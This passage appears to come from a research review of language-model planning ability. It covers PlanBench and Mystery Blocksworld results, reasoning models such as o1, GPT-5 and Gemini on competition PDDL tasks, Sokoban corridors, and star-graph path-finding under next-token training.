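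One of these related tasks helps explain the failures. The model receives an arrangement and a list of valid actions, and has to describe the arrangement that results, which requires no search. GPT-4 got only 31.8% right. If it loses track of the blocks when given the actions, it will probably also lose track of them when choosing its own. Some of its invalid plans may therefore come more from losing track of the blocks than from being unable to compare plans.

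Valmeekam and colleagues also scored GPT-4's plans more leniently. In the most lenient version, they ignored all preconditions and assumed that no action could undo another's effect. Under these rules, a plan achieves "A on B" if it includes stacking A on B at any point. Many plans still failed, which means they omitted an action the goal directly required. Poor tracking of the blocks can't easily explain that omission.

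### Scores from 2022 to 2024

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), an early account of the benchmark, found that GPT-3, InstructGPT-3 and BLOOM, an open model, all did badly at both planning tasks. It also reported a preliminary human score of 70% for optimal planning, so people don't always find the shortest plan for these small problems. A later 2023 study with the same main title found that GPT-4 did better than earlier GPT models and that fine-tuning, or further training on the task, had only a limited effect.

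Models might do well on Blocksworld because their training data includes a lot of text about blocks. To test this, Valmeekam and colleagues created Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the problem's actions and conditions. Picking up a block becomes "attack", unstacking it becomes "feast", putting it down becomes "succumb" and stacking it becomes "overcome". A clear block is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block "craves" the one beneath it. Another version uses random strings of letters and digits as names. A planning program treats all three versions alike, because it uses only the actions' preconditions and effects.

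Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested later models on the same 600 problems, both with one solved example in the prompt and with none. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of six of the models solved.

| Model | Blocksworld, no example | Blocksworld, one example | Mystery, no example | Mystery, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35.0 | 34.3 | 0.2 | 4.3 |
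| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 28.3 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3 | 48.1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 57.6 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.2 | 12.6 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 47.3 | 0.8 | 3.5 |

These are ordinary language models, without the training in written reasoning that came later. Their best score on plain Blocksworld was 62.6%, from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On the Mystery version, the best score was 4.3%, from GPT-4 with one example in the prompt, and most models solved nothing without an example. Models that scored higher on the plain version didn't reliably score higher on the Mystery version. Llama 3.1 405B also did much better on plain Blocksworld without an example than with one, so a model's score depends on the prompt as well as on its ability.

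The 600 problems remained in use as a test after newer models replaced these ones. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) used them, along with a version of Mystery Blocksworld.

### The retrieval explanation

Kambhampati and colleagues explain such results as approximate retrieval. On this account, an ordinary language model answers a planning problem by producing text that resembles the plans in its training data, without working out whether each action is possible. It often succeeds on problems that look familiar but usually fails when the wording is strange. In the original PlanBench paper, Valmeekam and colleagues similarly attribute GPT-4's successes to pattern matching, arguing that a model that was reasoning should still have solved the problems after the renaming.

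Even if a model had never seen a Blocksworld test, its training data could have included close relatives of many test problems for it to retrieve. Blocksworld has appeared in planning papers for decades, and there are few distinct small problems. Three blocks allow only 156 combinations of a starting arrangement and a different final one. Five blocks allow 250,500, but many of these differ only in the blocks' names, and ignoring the names leaves about 2,100. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025), a survey, describes Mystery Blocksworld as a way to test whether planning domains have leaked into the training data.

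GPT-4's fall from 34% to 4% is strong evidence that it wasn't applying a general procedure to whatever preconditions and effects the prompt stated. But the drop doesn't show that GPT-4 retrieved the plans it got right, because a model that had learned a real method for stacking blocks would show the same drop if its method depended on familiar words such as "on" and "table". Such a model could solve arrangements it had never seen, but would fail when the prompt described a block on the table as a "planet".

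Renaming also adds difficulties that have little to do with planning. Words such as "feast" and "craves" bring in irrelevant meanings, and "attack" may bring in harmful ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no answers to the Mystery problems because a safety filter rated them as possibly dangerous. Random strings avoid these meanings, but the model has to copy them exactly and keep track of what each one stands for. GPT-4 solved only 2% of the random-string problems.

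To separate translation from planning, Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 in their 2024 evaluation what each Mystery term meant in the language of blocks. The prompt suggested that the model work in those terms and translate its answer back. Language models are good at translating between equivalent descriptions, so if GPT-4 could combine this skill with its ability to stack blocks, it should have come much closer to its score on the plain version of the test. It reached only 10%.

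This makes it hard to blame the low Mystery score on the vocabulary alone. GPT-4 could not reliably combine two things it could often do separately, which is a serious limitation in planning. But the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4 solved the plain problems.

If GPT-4 were searching step by step from the starting arrangement, one would expect it to do better on problems with shorter solutions, but it did not do so consistently. Valmeekam and colleagues see this as a natural result of predicting the next token whatever the problem. The result is consistent with retrieval, but also with other methods in which difficulty doesn't depend on the length of the shortest plan.

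### The argument from constant time per token

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that a system which spends constant time on each token can't do principled reasoning by itself. This argument doesn't depend on test scores. Two planning problems can have equally short solutions even though one takes far more search to solve. A model that writes only the plan spends about the same time on both, so it can't be adjusting its computation to the amount of search each needs.

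The argument is sound as a general limit on what one forward pass can do, but it doesn't explain the low Blocksworld scores. The recipe of putting everything on the table needs computation that grows in proportion to the number of blocks, and its plans can grow at the same rate, so the computation per action stays roughly constant. A language model runs at least one forward pass per action, usually several, and it can read the actions it has already written.

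An ordinary program keeps an up-to-date record of where the blocks are, but a model that writes only actions has to reconstruct their positions from the starting arrangement and the plan so far. This may be difficult for long plans, and GPT-4's poor score at predicting the results of actions suggests that it was difficult even for short ones. But this difficulty comes from tracking the blocks, and it would remain even if a problem needed no search.

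The argument is stronger for shortest plans. If no fast method can find the shortest plan for every problem, then a model that spends a fixed time on each token of a short plan can't always find the shortest one. But the same limit applies to any fast program, so it isn't specific to language models.

When a model reasons in writing, the limit no longer applies to the whole answer. In Blocksworld, the model can write down the arrangement after each action, detect that its next action would undo half of the goal, and try another order. But writing more text doesn't guarantee a good search. Valmeekam and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompting ordinary models to reason step by step was brittle and didn't scale well to larger problems.

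### What changed with o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that produces reasoning tokens, hidden from the user, before it answers. Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within a week, without giving it a solved example:

| Test | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 97.8% | 40 seconds |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 52.8% | 83 seconds |
| Random strings | 37.3% | 111 seconds |

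Fast Downward solved every problem in all three versions, in about a quarter of a second each. But o1-preview did far better than any ordinary model, and it solved more than half of the Mystery problems, which undermines the broad claim that language models can only plan when the wording is familiar. Its score still depended on the names, since a solver that used only the preconditions and effects would have scored the same on every version. It also took more than twice as long on the obfuscated problems, even though their solutions were not longer. The length of the plan therefore did not determine how long o1-preview took, although the constant-time argument requires that it does.

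The researchers introduced the random strings partly because o1-preview might have seen Mystery Blocksworld in its training data. The lower score is consistent with that, but they also changed the prompt format, and random strings may be harder to work with.

Longer plans lowered o1-preview's score more than new names did. On 110 plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 actions, it solved only 23.6%, and most of its successes needed fewer than 28 actions. A model that completes 97.8% of eight-action plans would still complete about 89% of 40-action plans if its mistakes were independent and equally likely at each action. Either o1-preview made more mistakes per action as the problems grew, or something else limited it. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that this early version had a cap on its reasoning tokens, which may have lowered its scores.

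The prompt for the longer problems asked for any valid plan, so the recipe of putting every block on the table would have solved all of them. In one example with six blocks in a single tower, the recipe takes 20 actions. o1-preview's plan has 22 actions and goes wrong at the fourth, which stacks block b on block c while block e is still on top of c. This mistake is a failure to keep track of the blocks, and the model could have avoided it without a better search for alternatives, but one example can't show why the model usually failed.

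Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether o1-preview could recognise an impossible problem. They changed the goals of 100 small problems so that no plan could work, for example by requiring C to be on D and D to be on C. The model identified 27% as impossible and gave a complete but invalid plan for 54%. In one case, its explanation treated a condition as met because it had been true earlier in the plan. With random strings, the model identified only 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

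Gupta and Nau show that a Blocksworld problem has a solution whenever the goal describes a possible arrangement of the available blocks. A solver can therefore identify an unsolvable problem by checking the goal alone, whereas in other domains proving that no plan exists can require a very large search. The low score is a poor result for o1-preview, but it doesn't measure how thoroughly the model searched.

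### What a Blocksworld score can establish

A model can produce a valid plan without search, from memory or by following the recipe, so a high PlanBench score doesn't show which method it used. A low score is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost track of the blocks, misread an unfamiliar name or run out of reasoning tokens. Corrêa and colleagues report much stronger results with newer reasoning models, described in the next section, but those models might have learned to follow a simple rule more reliably.

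The length of o1-preview's reasoning could provide more direct evidence of whether it searched. If it searched systematically in its written reasoning, it should have written more on problems that required examining more arrangements. Valmeekam and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens it used on Blocksworld did not track the number of states a search would have to expand. This counts against a systematic search, but the model might have compared a few alternatives in some other way. OpenAI hid the reasoning, so the researchers could not read it to find out.

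These tests also can't show whether a model represents a goal internally, which the rhyme experiments tried to establish. The prompt states the goal, and the researchers did not look for the intermediate arrangements in the models' activations. A behavioural test of search would need problems that simple rules can't solve, such as finding shortest plans when many deadlocks overlap. It would also need to separate choosing actions from tracking their effects, since a model can choose a sensible strategy and still fail at the tracking.

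## Frontier models on competition planning tasks

In September 2024, o1-preview solved nearly all of the small Blocksworld problems but fewer than a quarter of the larger ones. Valmeekam and colleagues described progress on PlanBench before the model's release as "surprisingly slow". In March 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp wrote in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that language models fail to plan reliably, and that explicit "reasoning" still produces incorrect plans. By November, the same three researchers had found a model that solved as many competition tasks as a strong planning program.

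### Eight domains and 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, an event at which researchers compare planning programs. Besides Blocksworld, they are:

- Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches to children, some of whom have allergies
- Floortile: send robots across a floor to paint its tiles in a pattern
- Miconic: take passengers to their floors in an elevator
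- Rovers: coordinate planetary rovers that collect samples and transmit data
- Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares
- Spanner: collect spanners and use them to tighten nuts at a gate
- Transport: deliver packages by vehicle

The researchers generated 45 new tasks for each domain, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Many are far larger than PlanBench problems. The Blocksworld tasks have 5 to 477 blocks, compared with 3 to 5 in PlanBench's main set.

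Each prompt gave the task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for actions, preconditions and effects. It also included a list of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. The models had one attempt at each task and could not use tools, so they could not write and run a planning program. The validator VAL checked every plan, and any valid plan counted, regardless of length.

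The first version of *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* compared three reasoning models with a planner called LAMA. The latest version adds older and newer models and a planner that does better than LAMA. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each of five systems solved, both with the original names and with every name replaced by a random string.

| System | Original names | Random strings |
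|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best planner when the tasks kept their original names, and three fewer when random strings replaced the names. These differences are small for a test with one attempt per task, so the two are roughly level. The gap between OpenAI's models is much larger. GPT-5 solved ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1, although the tested versions are dated only four months apart.

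### Different strengths behind similar totals

The first version of the study reports that GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and LAMA 204, but they succeeded in different domains. This table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain. LAMA's results are the same with random strings.

| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random strings | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
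| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |

GPT-5 owes its overall score to Spanner and Childsnack. In the other six domains, it solved 122 of 270 tasks, while LAMA solved 171.

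One rule is enough to solve Spanner tasks, which is to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate and then tighten the nuts. A model that notices this rule can apply it to a task of any size. LAMA, a general-purpose program that searches for a plan in each new task, solved only small Spanner tasks, with plans of at most 21 actions. GPT-5's lead on Spanner is therefore evidence that it can find or remember a good rule, but not that it searches better than LAMA.

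The models do worse in Sokoban and Rovers, where it is harder to find a single rule that works. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a task impossible. Choosing a push may therefore require looking many moves ahead.

Miconic is different because delivering passengers one at a time always works, but GPT-5 still failed ten of the tasks that LAMA solved. Plans can be very long, with LAMA's longest containing over 1,400 actions, so even a model using this method has to apply it hundreds of times without a mistake.

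The three models in the first version of the study produced several valid plans with more than 500 actions. A model with an independent 1% chance of error on each action would complete a 500-action plan less than 1% of the time, so these models must have been much more accurate than that on the tasks they solved.

### Disguised tasks

GPT-5 solved 53 fewer tasks when random strings replaced the names, so it must have relied on the meanings of words to solve some of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nine fewer overall, but the change varied by domain. It solved seven more Blocksworld tasks and nine more Spanner tasks, but 14 fewer Miconic tasks. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since each model had one attempt.

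In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed Blocksworld's vocabulary without changing the problems' structure. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40% with all of them replaced. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or impossible. So the names can still affect whether a language model follows a domain's rules.

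Longer reasoning seems to compensate for some of the difficulty that obfuscation adds. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro used substantially more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks it solved than on the ordinary ones. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. The model typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens before solving a Mystery Blocksworld problem, far more than it needed for ordinary Blocksworld.

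Obfuscation may also fail to hide a task's domain. Corrêa and colleagues report that models recognised some of the obfuscated domains. A model that matches four actions with meaningless names to lifting and stacking blocks can apply what it has learned about Blocksworld, including the rule of unstacking everything before building, which the researchers also found models using.

A model could therefore succeed on an obfuscated task without working out its strategy from the preconditions and effects alone, but it would still have to connect unfamiliar symbols to a strategy and apply the strategy correctly. GPT-4 could rarely do this, even when the prompt told it what each disguised term meant.

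### Shortest plans in Blocksworld

The competition tasks test satisficing planning, so they don't show whether models can find short plans. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, tested this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In their Blocksworld problems, target blocks are buried in different towers, and the goal is to stack the targets in a given order. In most of the problems, no tower contains more than one target. The length of the shortest plan is then

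C = 2 · Σ d(b) + 2(m − 1),

where m is the number of targets and d(b) is the number of blocks on top of target b. Each covering block takes two actions to move to the table. Every target except the lowest then takes two actions to put in place. In one small problem, seven blocks cover one target and three cover the other, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 = 22 actions.

The researchers made four sets of problems, each harder in a different way:

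| What increases | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and height of towers, number of targets | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Number of towers and targets | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| Height of towers, with one target | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| Number of towers, with two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

In the first set, Gemini found the shortest plan for each of the 15 easiest problems, which need up to 422 actions, but solved only one of the remaining 18. Across all four sets, it found a valid plan for 61 of 174 problems and a shortest plan for 43. Bohnet and colleagues say the model tracks the optimum with near-perfect precision, but this is true only of some of the sets, and only when the model finds a plan. They also report a success rate of about 58% for the problems with two targets per tower, but their detailed results show 18 successes out of 50, or 36%.

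LAMA solved fewer problems than Gemini in every set, and a planner designed to find shortest plans solved almost none. But the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, while Corrêa and colleagues gave LAMA 30 minutes. The result shows that Gemini can find short plans for some problems that these planners can't solve in a minute, but not how they would compare if the planners had more time.

Most of these problems also lack the deadlocks that make optimal planning in Blocksworld hard. With one target per tower, the solver can produce a shortest plan by clearing the targets and stacking them in order. When each tower contained two targets, the order of moves mattered more, and Gemini found the shortest plan for only five of 50 problems. Most of its other valid plans were 25% to 35% longer than the shortest plan.

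The amount of reasoning also suggests that Gemini followed a procedure. In its successful attempts, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in the shortest plan, whatever the size of the problem. If it had compared many alternative plans, token use would probably have grown faster than plan length. Google provides only summaries of the model's reasoning, but in one of them the model lists the blocks above each target and then clears them from the top down, which fits this account. Bohnet and colleagues think the model simulates the changing arrangement step by step, though they can't rule out that it repeats a learned pattern.

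Gemini could also do this without the vocabulary of blocks. The researchers rewrote the problems as instructions for moving nodes around a graph, with the table as the root. In the first set, Gemini found the shortest solution for 14 of the 33 rewritten problems. One of these needed 1,284 actions, and Gemini had failed the same problem when it was about blocks. But it also failed the smallest rewritten problem, so size alone didn't determine whether it succeeded.

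### Long corridors

Some planning tasks are difficult for language models even when there is nothing to decide. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a box in between. The player only has to keep moving in one direction until the box reaches the goal. The researchers tested corridor lengths from 5 to 100 and limited each model to 32,768 tokens for its reasoning and answer.

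DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B all did well on short corridors but struggled when the solution had more than about 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to counting. If a model has a probability p of miscounting at each step, its chance of solving a corridor of length ℓ is about

(1 − p)^ℓ.

With p = 2.3%, for example, a model would solve half of the corridors of length 30 but only a tenth of those of length 100.

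Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers let GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in PDDL and pass the description to a planning program. The model no longer had to choose or count moves, but its results improved only modestly. It often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong problem.

On long corridors, the models also often repeated the same action or piece of reasoning until they ran out of tokens. Sometimes a model's solution put the player on the goal square, as if the box were not in the way.

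Monti and colleagues suggest that these results reflect a limit of the models' architecture that longer reasoning might not overcome. Later results make this less likely. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested other models on corridors of length 90 to 100. GPT-5 solved 34%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 78% and Gemini 3 Flash 76%, compared with about 13% for GPT-5-mini in the original study. Some language models can therefore solve corridors three times as long as those the first three models failed on. Monti and colleagues also warn that success or failure in a corridor may not carry over to richer tasks.

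### PlanBench in 2026

La Malfa and colleagues designed a system in which a language model translates a task into PDDL and a planning program solves it. To measure the benefit, they also tested the models alone on the same tasks. On its own, Gemini 3 Flash solved between 97% and 99% of the problems in each of four PlanBench domains, including 97% in Mystery Blocksworld, where no ordinary model had scored above 4.3% in the 2024 tests. Adding the planner barely changed its results.

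GPT-5.4, the newest model tested in these studies, did much worse. Without the planner, it solved 33% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems and between 7% and 49% in the other three domains. With the planner, it solved 100% in three of the four. The smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged about 77% across these domains without the planner, compared with about 28% for GPT-5.4.

It would be surprising if GPT-5.4 were really so much worse at planning. A difference in settings could explain its low scores. GPT-5.4 can run with its written reasoning turned off, as Xu and colleagues ran it in their path-finding study. If it wrote little or no reasoning before answering here, its scores would resemble those of earlier models that had to answer at once.

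Other recent results vary just as widely. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores of 6.2% for GPT-5.2 and 60.5% for Claude 4.6 on what appear to be PlanBench's 600 Mystery problems. A recent model can therefore still score low, and any comparison needs to state how much each model could reason before answering.

La Malfa and colleagues' scoring method adds some uncertainty. They used 50 problems per domain and asked GPT-5-mini to judge whether each plan matched a reference solution. When GPT-5-mini judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the PlanBench scores varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. That variation is too small to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but a 97% score from such a judge is less reliable than the same score from a validator.

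### Why the scores rose

Written reasoning is the most obvious difference between the models that fail and those that succeed. In the competition study, the prompt told the models to provide only the plan, so GPT-4.1 had to produce its first action almost immediately, while GPT-5 could reason in hidden text first. In that text, GPT-5 could work through more dependent steps and write down the state after each action.

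But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 also differ in their training, so we can't attribute all of the increase, from 20 tasks to 205, to written reasoning. A better experiment would compare the same model with its reasoning on and off.

Encouraging an ordinary model to write more has a much smaller effect. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) compared six ways of prompting four models on 50 tasks. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning or an outline raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points in three of the models, but none of these gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. More elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct question, with no clear benefit. Prompting alone may not teach a model to use the extra text well.

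Reinforcement learning may provide that skill. A model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to rewarded results, such as correct final answers. The model can learn to check its work or abandon a failed attempt because doing so leads to more correct answers. Developers trained DeepSeek R1 and similar reasoning models this way.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this training matters for planning. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* compared QwQ-32B, whose training included reinforcement learning, with distilled models from DeepSeek, which learned to reason by imitating text from a larger reasoning model. QwQ-32B did very well on Mystery Blocksworld, while the distilled models did particularly badly. Both kinds of model write out their reasoning, so writing it out can't be the only cause of the difference. The models also differ in other ways, so a proper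 test would start from one base model and change only the training method.

Familiarity with the domains could also have raised the scores. Models probably didn't remember complete plans, because the competition tasks were new, but the domains have been public since at least 2023, so a model could have learned a good strategy for Spanner or Childsnack from text about planning. Replacing names with random strings lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only slightly, but models can recognise a disguised domain, so this drop doesn't measure the full effect of familiarity.

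To tell whether a model has a general ability to plan or is just familiar with the test domains, researchers need unpublished domains. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues created two. If a strong reasoning model did as well in new domains of this kind as in old ones of similar difficulty, familiarity would be a poor explanation of its success.

The evidence so far best supports explaining the models' success by a combination of written reasoning and training that makes the reasoning useful. Ordinary models that answer at once still do badly on obfuscated tasks, and prompting them to reason helps only a little. Familiarity probably explains part of the success in repetitive domains, but it less easily explains valid plans with hundreds of actions in tasks the models had never seen.

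These results partly resolve the apparent conflict between the rhyming and block-stacking results. The low scores came from older models, most of which answered without written reasoning, and the claim that language models in general can't solve such puzzles is no longer accurate. But the new results don't show that the computation behind a rhyme could also solve a block puzzle, because Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared its rhyme without writing any reasoning, while the strongest results on planning tasks come from models that may write thousands of tokens first.

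### What classical planners still do better

Unlike a planner such as LAMA, which returns either a valid plan or no plan, a language model can confidently return a complete plan that contains an impossible action. Corrêa and colleagues used the validator VAL to reject such plans, and anyone with a formal description of the task can do the same. Plans that pass this check are safe to rely on, but the check can't supply a plan when the model fails to find one.

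Models are also poor at recognising that no plan exists. Ten of the 50 tasks that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used were impossible, and the models identified this in fewer than 10% of their attempts. They rarely called a solvable task impossible, so they seem to treat every task as solvable.

Planners also need far less computing hardware. In the competition study, LAMA used one processor core and at most 8 gibibytes of memory. Corrêa and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of memory on graphics processors, yet R1 solved 47 fewer tasks than LAMA, even with the original names.

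Producing a plan is also easier for language models than carrying one out step by step. In the study by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to submit a complete plan. When models instead acted in a simulator, where one impossible action ended the attempt, the best result was 40%. The simulator shouldn't have made the tasks harder, because a model could have worked out the whole plan before acting. The models could also check the current state at any time, but they usually acted without checking.

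## Finding a path without writing out the steps

In path-finding tests on graphs, as in the rhyme studies, the model doesn't write out its reasoning. It has to answer in a single forward pass. Researchers choose how many dependent steps the answer requires, which can be many more than a rhyme requires.

### A star graph with two arms

The usual test uses a star graph, in which several arms of equal length run outwards from a central node. Suppose node 5 is at the centre and there are two arms of three nodes each, 8–2–9 and 3–7–1. The model receives the edges in random order, followed by the start and the target:

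7–1, 5–8, 2–9, 3–7, 5–3, 8–2; start 5; target 9

The model has to name the first node on the path from 5 to 9. The only candidates are 8 and 3. Each has two edges, one of which leads to 5, so nothing near the centre shows which is correct. A model that guesses between them is right half the time.

To do better, the model can trace the path back from the target. Node 9 appears only in the edge 2–9, so the path must come through 2. The other edge containing 2 is 8–2, and 8 is next to 5, so the answer is 8. The model must find 2 before it can look for the other edge containing 2. Arms of two nodes would be too short for this test, because the answer would share an edge with the target.

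A model could also start at the centre and follow every arm at once until one reaches 9. This takes about as many steps as tracing back, but the model has to keep track of all the arms. If there are only two, it can follow just one and choose the other if that one doesn't reach 9.

A model tracing back from the target doesn't have to compare alternatives, because only one route leads to the centre. A high score on star graphs is therefore evidence that a model can take several dependent steps, but not that it searches. The task resembles backward planning in a couplet, since the model has to choose an early token to suit a later one. In the star graph, however, the prompt states the end point, and the model needs a chain of lookups to get from there to the first node.

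### What models discover from answers alone

Xu and colleagues tested whether models can discover this method when the training data gives only the final answer. For the graph above, the data would include the answer 8 but not the fact that the path runs through 2. Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, meaning the number of nodes in each arm, so it couldn't learn the method on short arms first and then extend it to longer ones. The researchers also numbered the nodes at random so that memorising graphs wouldn't help a model solve new ones.

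The smallest model was an eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs. They also fine-tuned four Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fine-tuning was not available for GPT-5.4, so they only prompted it, with either no solved examples or three.

Guessing is right more often when there are fewer arms, so the researchers converted accuracy into a skill score. For a graph with k arms,

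skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Skill is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect model. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 on a graph with two arms and 0.67 on a graph with ten. The researchers tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms, and they counted a model as succeeding at a given depth if it clearly beat chance for at least one of these numbers of arms.

| Model | Method | Greatest depth above chance |
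|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted, no examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompted, three examples | 7 |

GPT-4o is far larger than the small transformer, yet it learned to go only two steps deeper. Scale helped more with the number of arms. The small transformer failed on graphs with ten arms even at depth 3, while Qwen 2.5 7B solved them perfectly. Graph size doesn't explain the limit on depth, because GPT-4o learned graphs with ten arms of three nodes (31 nodes in total) but not graphs with two arms of six (13 in total).

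During training, a model first learned to name some neighbour of the centre, which brought it up to chance. It then either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at chance while it memorised the training graphs. The outcome could be erratic. At depth 5, Qwen 3 32B learned graphs with four and five arms almost perfectly but remained at chance on those with two or three. A model that can trace five steps among five arms presumably has the capacity to do so among two, so luck in training may have played a part.

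Attention patterns in the small transformer suggest that it learned to trace the path back from the target. With four or five arms, the last token attended to the target in the early layers and to edges progressively nearer the centre in later layers. With two arms, this pattern was absent even when the model succeeded, perhaps because it used elimination. The researchers did not intervene on this attention, so the evidence is weaker than the evidence for planned words in Haiku.

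The fine-tuned models could use the method on longer arms than those they had trained on. Qwen 3 32B, trained on depth 5, still beat chance at depth 8, but the same base model never beat chance when trained directly on depth 6. Xu and colleagues give depth 8 as the greatest any model reached this way, although their detailed results put GPT-4o four steps beyond its training depth, which would be depth 9.

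Qwen 2.5 7B had trained on arms of three nodes. In 95% of its errors on other graphs, including those with longer arms, it named a node on the correct arm other than the first. If the arm were 8–2–9–4 and the target 4, for example, it might answer 2, one step short of the correct answer, 8. A backward trace from the target would pass through these nodes, so the errors are better evidence of intermediate states than any of the couplet experiments provided.

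In a control experiment, the researchers trained models to write the path backwards from the target, one node at a time, before giving the answer. The Qwen models learned this within about 20 training updates and solved graphs of depth 20 almost perfectly. The method itself is easy to learn, so the difficulty lies in finding and running it without writing out the steps.

The exact numbers are uncertain. GPT-4o trained on only 100 graphs, compared with 2,000 to 10,000 for the Qwen models, so it might reach greater depths with more data. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data alone would remove the limit, because performance falls so abruptly from one depth to the next and because the open models failed despite having more examples. GPT-5.4 was only prompted, and fine-tuning worked better than prompting in the other models they tested, so its figure is a lower bound.

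### How next-token training teaches a shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan had introduced this task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) and reported that their models failed at it completely. The models had to write the whole path from the centre to the target, which for the graph above is 5, 8, 2, 9. In ordinary training, known as teacher forcing, a model predicts each token with all the correct earlier tokens in its input. When it learns to predict 2, its input already contains 5 and 8, so it only has to find the edge that leads outwards from 8 and can ignore the target.

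Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every node except the first, because several edges lead out from the centre. Once a model has learned the cheat, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn to trace back, so it has to learn the whole method from predicting the first node.

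Learning this way is hard because a partly correct method earns no credit. Suppose the model has to combine l operations and has |C| candidates for each. If changing any one operation makes the first node wrong, training has to find the right combination among |C|^l. With five candidates and four operations, there would be 625 combinations, and the nearly correct ones would give no sign of progress. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a version of this claim under simplifying assumptions. Real training adjusts numbers gradually, so the proof helps explain why the first node is difficult more than it predicts how any particular network will behave.

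Their experiments fit the account. They trained a small transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. The models fitted up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the path only about as often as they would have by choosing an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first node, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

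To remove the cheat, the researchers tried "teacherless" training, in which they replaced the correct path in the input with copies of a meaningless token, so that the model had to work out every node from the graph. This was too hard for the models to learn on most graphs, but on some of the easier ones they solved new examples. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes of the path first, as one would expect if it was working back from the target. A follow-up, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), treats this partial success as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the failure under standard training.

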